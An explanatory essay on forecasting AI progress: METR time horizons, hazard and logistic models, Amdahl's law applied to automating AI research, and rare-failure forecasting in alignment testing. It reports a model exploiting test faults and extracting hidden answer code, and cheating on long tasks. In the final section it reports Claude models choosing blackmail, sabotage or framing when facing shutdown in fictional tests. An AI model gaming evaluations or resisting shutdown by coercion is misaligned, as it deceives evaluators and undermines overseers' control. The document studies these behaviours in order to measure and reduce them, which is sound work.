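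### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has three main steps:

1. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
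2. It runs the agent on every task, usually about six times, and scores each run as a pass or a fail.
3. It fits a curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The horizon applies only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained software problems. For tasks that require looking at a computer screen, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

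The best agent in the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent reliability and 15 minutes at 80 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The longest horizons are for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from April, at 17.4 hours for 50 percent and 3.1 hours for 80 percent. The 50 percent horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days.

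### A task set that is running out

The 17.4-hour figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

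Cheating makes the strongest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50 percent horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Other models cheat too. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

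As of October, METR had no reliable horizon for any leading model newer than Mythos Preview. For some kinds of software, the true horizon is probably much longer than 17 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that complete tasks that would take people weeks in another benchmark, MirrorCode.

### The constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet made a fatal mistake has the same chance of making one in each minute that the task would take a person. This would happen if longer tasks simply had more steps, each of which could end the attempt.

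The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is 59 minutes. A task of 118 minutes is two such stretches in a row, and the agent has to get through both, so its chance of success is ½ × ½, or 25 percent. A third stretch cuts the chance to 12.5 percent. If *T* is the half-life, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

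Setting this equal to a required success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at that rate:

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*p*)

At 80 percent reliability, the horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.322, times the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that is 19 minutes, which is close to the 15 minutes Kwa and colleagues found, given how noisy their data were. At 99 percent, the factor is 0.0145, or 1/69, and the horizon is 51 seconds.

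### The same conversion from METR's curve

METR fits a logistic curve with two parameters, the 50 percent horizon *h* and a slope *β*. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

ln(odds) = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*), so odds = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

We can calculate the slope from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, which are 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and *h*/*t*, the 50 percent horizon divided by the task length, is 59/15, or 3.93. The slope is therefore ln 4 / ln 3.93, or 1.01. If we round it to 1, the odds of success equal *h*/*t*. A success rate of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of 59 minutes, or 36 seconds.

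The two models predict similar success rates for short tasks because in both the chance of failure on such tasks is almost proportional to their length. They differ more on long tasks. For a task four times as long as the 50 percent horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts a 6 percent chance of success and the logistic curve predicts 20 percent.

If all of an agent's horizons double together, we can turn these fractions into a waiting time. In Ord's model, the 99 percent horizon has to grow 69-fold to reach today's 50 percent horizon, which takes log₂ 69, or about 6.1, doublings.

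| Required success rate | Horizon, constant hazard | Doublings needed | Horizon, logistic with slope 1 | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 of the 50% horizon | 1.6 | 1/4 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 1/9 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 1/99 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 1/999 | 10.0 |

If horizons double every 196 days, agents reach 99 percent reliability on tasks of a given length 39 months after they reach 50 percent in the constant-hazard model, and 43 months after in the logistic one. If horizons double every 129 days, the gaps are 26 and 28 months. The doubling time therefore affects the gap much more than the choice between these two models does. Each further nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes another 3.3 doublings, which resembles Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work.

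### If the curve changes shape

These waiting times are right only if the whole curve moves to longer tasks without changing shape. Developers might instead teach agents to do much longer tasks without correcting their occasional mistakes on short ones. The 50 percent horizon would then grow, but the 99 percent horizon might hardly move.

At 80 percent, the conversion has worked fairly well so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Ten months later, GPT-5.2 had an 80 percent horizon of about 66 minutes. The logistic curve predicts a wait of two doublings, or 8.5 to 13 months. Kwa and colleagues also found almost the same doubling time at 80 percent as at 50 percent. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but it doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon.

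Extending METR's curves to 99 percent reliability shows why. The first two columns of figures below come from the data Metavert lists, and the last is calculated from them using the logistic formula.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 46 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
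| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.4 minutes |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled while the implied 99 percent horizon fell by more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50 percent horizon is about half that of Opus 4.6, but its implied 99 percent horizon is ten times as long. The agents' reliability on short tasks probably doesn't differ this much. A more likely explanation is that a two-parameter curve can't fit very easy and very hard tasks separately, so a few results at either end change the slope and every figure extrapolated from it.

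METR's March note demonstrates this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80 percent horizon almost doubled. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the 50 percent horizon and lowered the 80 percent horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 percent horizon by a factor of two. Using the same slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. If that slope is right, much of the variation in the last column of the table is noise.

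Measuring the 99 percent horizon directly would avoid the extrapolation, but METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. That agrees with the 3/*n* rule for clean test miles, since 3/300 is 1 percent. Far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks could be allowed to be faulty. If faulty tasks kept every model from scoring above 98 percent, METR would have to put every model's 99 percent horizon at zero.

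### Random failure and persistent inability

An AI agent with a 50 percent success rate on one-hour tasks might have an even chance of completing any of them each time it tries. Or it might always complete half of the tasks and always fail the other half, because each of those contains a step it can't do.

With a half-life of 59 minutes, the constant-hazard model gives the agent a 1.17 percent chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Success would fall with task length in the same way if the agent never slipped at random but couldn't do 1.17 percent of all minute-long steps, scattered randomly over the tasks. Half of all 59-minute tasks and a quarter of all 118-minute tasks would then contain no such step. METR's fit would therefore give identical horizons in both cases.

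Retries help only if failure is random. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 99.2 percent chance of succeeding at least once in seven. If a checker can recognise the success and the failed attempts do no harm, the user can get 99 percent reliability from the existing model. An agent that can't do half of the tasks will still complete only half of them, however many times it tries. It needs new training or a new method, just as the sequencing laboratories needed a new method when their short reads couldn't cross long repeats.

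If an agent fails at the same tasks every time, users can at least find out which ones. A company that needs the same report every week can test an agent on it a few hundred times. If the agent never fails, the company can delegate that report with some confidence, even if the agent's average success rate on reports of that length is 50 percent.

Real agents are somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was 50 percent, its overall rate was also 50 percent, and unlimited retries would raise it only to about 67 percent. Some of the consistent failures may be bad luck, though, because an agent with a 20 percent chance per attempt fails six times in a row about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6 had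 more mixed results on harder tasks. According to Planned Obsolescence, it solved 14 tasks longer than eight hours at least sometimes, but only four of them reliably.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites two measurements, both from METR's data, of the mix between random failures and tasks an agent can never do. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of an agent on a task all had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. The ordinary horizon is the length at which it has an even chance of succeeding once. If failures occur at a constant rate, the four-run length should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, because four runs are as risky as one task four times as long. If every task is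 either always or never possible for the agent, the two lengths should be the same. On average, the four-run length was shorter by a factor of about 2.4.

A forecaster who treats all failures as random will therefore expect too much from retries. But retries can still bring easy gains, especially in software, where an agent can often test its own work, and a forecaster who treats all failures as persistent will miss them.

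### Does the hazard change during a task?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) replaced Ord's constant hazard with one that can rise or fall. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive, has an extra parameter *k*:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gives typical values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, and accepts that the constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong.

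This makes 99 percent reliability look much more distant. Under the Weibull curve, the ratio between the 50 and 99 percent horizons is 69^(1/*k*) instead of 69. For *k* = 0.6 that is about 1,160, or 10.2 doublings, which would take 43 or 66 months depending on which of the two doubling times is used. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, though both fit the data about equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls horizons at 99 percent "deeply uncertain".

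A curve of this kind can fall even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half 180 minutes. Average success on one-hour tasks is then 46 percent. If the overall hazard were also constant, average success on three-hour tasks would be 0.46³, or 10 percent. It is actually 25 percent, because the agent still completes half of the easier tasks. The overall hazard therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

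Zhao proves that a logistic curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, no matter how much data METR collects with one run per task. Repeated runs give more information. In Zhao's main reanalyses of METR's data, none of the results clearly favoured a falling hazard, and for several of the strongest models they pointed to a rising one. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

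That kind of assumption failed when Zhao tested it on long chains of simple arithmetic. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 100 problems in a 24-step version, and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for agents that write software.

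In the same experiments, Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24, and its error rate on those steps fell back to the level of a short problem. Dividing a long job into shorter ones might therefore make an agent more reliable, but only if someone or something can check the result after each one.

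## Automating most of AI research

Dividing a long job into short tasks and checking each result can make AI agents more reliable, but the job may then go only as fast as people can divide and check. Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, and agents take over the work that used to fill 90 of them. Even if the agents finish instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so making them better at that work can't speed up the project more than tenfold.

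### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. His law in its usual form is:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time spent on tasks the machine takes over, and *s* is how many times faster the machine does them. The work left to people still takes 1 − *p* of the original time, and the machine's work takes *p*/*s*. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

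| Share of working time automated | Speed-up if the machine is 10 times faster | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the ceiling by ten, so most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last few percent.

The law assumes that the human part takes as long as before. If the team in the example needs ten extra days to check the agents' work, the project takes 20 days and the speed-up is only fivefold. The law also assumes that anyone on the team can do the remaining work. If the last ten days consist of decisions that only one senior scientist can make, and that scientist is already fully booked, the company may finish no more projects than before.

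Other assumptions make the ceiling too low, most importantly that people do not rearrange their work around the machine. A researcher who used to spend a week choosing the best of ten experiments might instead let agents run all ten. This replaces human thought with machine work, which raises the share *p* and therefore the ceiling.

Thomas Kwa of METR used the possibility that one kind of work can partly replace another to interpret an eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and each project needs a fixed amount of other work, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.8. Under those assumptions, researchers could never use more than twice as much code, however fast they got it, so the eightfold rise suggests that they found uses for extra code. A standard economic formula that allows for partial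 replacement gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old, and others at METR disagree with it. One reply to the note describes a team that can test more product ideas but finds good ones "about as often as before".

### What the companies' percentages count

No percentage that AI companies have published is quite the *p* in Amdahl's law. OpenAI's best-known figure is the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

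Coding agents' estimated success rate depends heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. At a 46 percent success rate, the average task takes 1.95 hours of human time, a 1.5-fold speed-up. At 79 percent the speed-up is 3.1-fold, and at 25 percent it is 1.2-fold. Even an agent that never failed would give only a ninefold speed-up unless people spent less time checking its work.

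The trend is hard to extrapolate. A straight line from March through October reaches 99 percent in February 2028, while steady growth in the odds reaches it around June 2029. Both projections assume that researchers keep delegating the same kinds of tasks, but OpenAI's task mix changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the rate even if the agents didn't improve. They may also start delegating harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the rate down, much as Waymo's move into harder streets held down its miles per disengagement.

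OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, explains how the company measured its agents' success between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it. OpenAI left out the uncertain cases, which makes the agents look more successful than they were if those cases failed more often than the rest. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

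Anthropic's measure is closer to *p* because it weights tasks by human working time. By that measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, the company's AI research and development would go at most 1.35 times as fast.

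### Research without a known answer

Most of these tasks have a fairly clear goal. Research also involves choosing what to study and deciding which results to trust, and the companies' percentages are a poor guide to how well agents do either.

In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said that people had come up with them. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

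Checking agents' results may also take a lot of human time. The day after OpenAI released its AI-generated mathematics in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Many of those proofs came with versions that a computer could check. Most AI research can't be checked that way, so people might have even more to review if agents produced it in bulk.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

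To measure the pace of progress directly, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

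METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. There was no control group, so a run of good human ideas could be mistaken for help from AI.

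Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers.

If the historical pace is 1 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7. That is more than 1.35, the maximum under Amdahl's law from speeding up only the work Claude led in August. AI probably also speeds up much of the work that people still lead, and the share of work Claude leads may have grown by October.

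### Dating automation by adding up gaps

A forecaster can also start from a benchmark and ask what a model that has mastered it still can't do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, the year its writers considered most likely, though their median dates were later. In the scenario's timelines supplement, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch used this approach, which they called "benchmarks and gaps", to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. They defined this as an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply.

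They first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, by extending the trend in scores. Then they added time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and real work:

- **Time horizon:** Agents have to complete projects that take a person about a month, instead of several hours.
- **Engineering complexity:** Real codebases can have hundreds of thousands of lines.
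- **Feedback loops:** Engineers often get a vague goal and no ready-made tests.
- **Parallel projects:** Several codebases may have to work together.
- **Specialisation:** An AI company has its own tools and unusual problems.
- **Cost and speed:** The AI has to be cheap and fast enough to run many more copies than there are human engineers.
- **Other gaps:** This is an allowance for anything missing from the list.

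The forecasters gave each gap a median length and a wide range. They could use METR's trend for the time horizon, but relied on judgement for most of the other lengths. Lifland's median was about a year and a half for the time horizon and less than two months for parallel projects. A simulation drew a length for every gap, shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research, and added it to the saturation date. For example, if a benchmark saturates in June 2026 and 30 months of gaps remain, the coder arrives in December 2028. If AI makes research 1.5 times faster on average, the gaps take 20 months and the date moves to February 2028.

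The method at least accounts for the work left after a benchmark is saturated. But adding up the time needed to close each gap assumes that companies close them one after another, when they could work on several at once. Coding is also only part of research, so *AI 2027* separately forecasts the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher.

The best-known critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous physicist titotal. One objection was to a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Such a curve reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date, and titotal showed the date came soon almost regardless of the starting horizon. Another objection was that the model implied larger past speed-ups from AI than the forecasters themselves believed.

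Lifland accepted the point about past speed-ups and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. An AI that can do everything a person can has no limit on the length of the tasks it can complete, so at some point its horizon has to grow faster than any steady doubling. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show when, and the forecast date depends on that timing.

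Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later acknowledged similar problems in a successor model based on time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend in time horizons accelerates. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

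Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75 percent as more data came in.

### Why the last part could limit the pace

OpenAI's September report makes the case that, as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit further progress. Computing power may also become a tighter limit once other obstacles are gone. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August.

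Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, sees signs of this in OpenAI's November data. Researchers' use of agents and the amount of code per contributor had risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if METR is right, a company with models almost as good as Anthropic's should show a similar acceleration. But experiments need chips as well as code, so the levelling off could mean that OpenAI was short of computing power rather than human attention. Researchers might also be running fewer, better experiments.

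Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* predicted that agents probably wouldn't complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028. Even if they did, it argued, the remaining gap to full automation of AI research would be unlikely to close by then.

### Why full automation could come in 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected automation soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher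 before 2029.

Under this definition, human labour no longer limits the pace of research through Amdahl's law. A company couldn't rely on automated researchers alone if some essential step still needed a person, so *p* would have to be 100 percent. Computing power and the time experiments take could still limit the pace.

The group used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
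|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of model capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

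The agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks, because METR's assessment influenced the update most. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI has raised the pace only 1.3-fold. In its most aggressive earlier forecast, the group gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a surprise could mean the model was wrong, as the group concluded, or the new measurement was too high. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

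Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Amdahl's law predicts that a bottleneck is hard to see early. With 26 percent of the work automated, the other 74 percent can still get faster in many ways, and the last few percent matter most once nearly everything else is automated.

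### What would tell them apart

The next measurements of the pace of progress should help distinguish early full automation from a bottleneck. One version of the AI Futures calculation assumes that AI had raised the pace to 1.2 times its historical level in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The extra speed grew 3.5-fold in those six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. Another six months of such growth would bring the pace to about 3.5 times the historical level in May 2027. A result near that would be strong evidence for early full automation, especially if it held up with other companies' models included. A pace still close to twice the historical level would be evidence for a bottleneck.

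Forecasters could also track the work that agents do worst. The work left to researchers is shrinking if agents' success rate on serving code rises from 25 percent towards the 79 percent for monitoring, and researchers begin to credit agents with most of the ideas behind new models. But if success rates in the easy categories approach 100 percent while researchers spend more of their day choosing experiments and checking results, the work left to them is starting to limit how fast research goes.

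Staff surveys are weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a true fourfold gain in productivity would be a reason to expect automation much sooner, but asks what Anthropic asked its staff and how long they spent answering. People can easily assume that producing four times as much code means getting four times as much research done.

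A slowdown in 2027 could come from deliberate pauses rather than a bottleneck. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. Longer pauses could lower the measured pace even if agents could do all the work.

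## Alignment tests and rare failures

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Companies test a model for bad behaviour before they release it, and the share of tests in which it misbehaves is the closest thing they have to a measure of how much of this work is done. A fall in that share from 10 percent to 1 doesn't show that 90 percent of the problem is solved, because a model gets far more queries in use than in any test, and some of its failures may do far more harm than others. It can also learn to behave better only in situations like the tests.

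### A small rate at a billion queries a day

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Suppose a model misbehaves once per million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing this, but at a billion queries a day the model will misbehave about 1,000 times a day. Zero failures in 1,000 queries is also compatible with a much higher failure rate, up to 0.3 percent by the 3/*n* rule, which would mean 3 million failures a day.

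An average rate also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose 999 of those 1,000 daily failures cost $10 each to fix and the other costs $1 million. Training away the 999 would cut the failure rate by 99.9 percent but the total cost by only about 1 percent.

The average failure rate is even less useful when users search for failures, as in deliberate misuse, because the worst query then matters more than the typical one. If somebody finds a query on which the model fails half the time, and 10,000 people each use it once, it produces about 5,000 failures.

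### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a small test. A model's answers vary, so a query that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. The method uses this variation in five steps:

1. Collect a small set of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
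2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the bad behaviour. One way is to sample many answers and count. For one specific answer, the researchers can calculate the chance directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token, so they can measure even a one-in-a-million chance.
3. Turn each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries, and keep the ten highest scores.
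4. Fit a straight line to the relationship between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and turn the resulting score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It says that under fairly general conditions the highest values follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the one called Gumbel, in which the share of queries scoring above *s* is close to e^(*as*+*b*) when *s* is high, with *a* negative. The riskiest of *n* queries will usually be near the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting e^(*as*+*b*) equal to 1/*n* and solving gives:

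*s* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The top score therefore rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries, which means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who saw no bad answers in a test of 1,000 queries would then expect 100,000 queries to include one that produces a bad answer in about one of every ten tries.

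The same fit gives the chance of at least one bad answer across the whole deployment. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested whether Claude models would give harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, that share was 72 percent.

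They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from the logarithms in the paper. The last two rows are for tests of 1,000 queries.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
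| Probability for the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 20-fold | 320-fold |

Extrapolating from the extremes clearly worked better than extrapolating from typical behaviour. But a 50-fold average error is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28 percent outside that range were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method fits a line to only ten scores, so one unusual query can change the slope. Its errors tended to be on the safe side, since it underestimated the worst query's risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

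The researchers also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and then had the same model follow them while choosing between two actions in made-up situations. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on a bell curve. When no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The method's advantage was smaller in these cases, which are the ones where a developer most needs a forecast.

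The deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast requires running all the queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they haven't shown that it does.

Their main assumption is that queries in deployment resemble those in the test but are more numerous. They suggest drawing the test from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real queries come in. This should work reasonably well for ordinary users whose habits change slowly. It is less reliable for attackers, who change their queries when the old ones fail, or for new uses that become possible only as models improve.

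A realistic test may be impossible for the worst failures. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could escape human control. Nobody would want to test a model in thousands of such situations, so developers have to test it in safe ones and hope that its good behaviour carries over to the dangerous ones.

### Whether better behaviour carries over

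Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios in which engineers were about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often they misbehaved in three such scenarios, which tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

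| Training text | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More text of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models had cut misbehaviour on the test by about 95 percent, but they were not equally well aligned. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit, although its training text showed the AI only discussing dilemmas that users faced. Anyone who saw only the test scores would have thought both models needed the same amount of further work.

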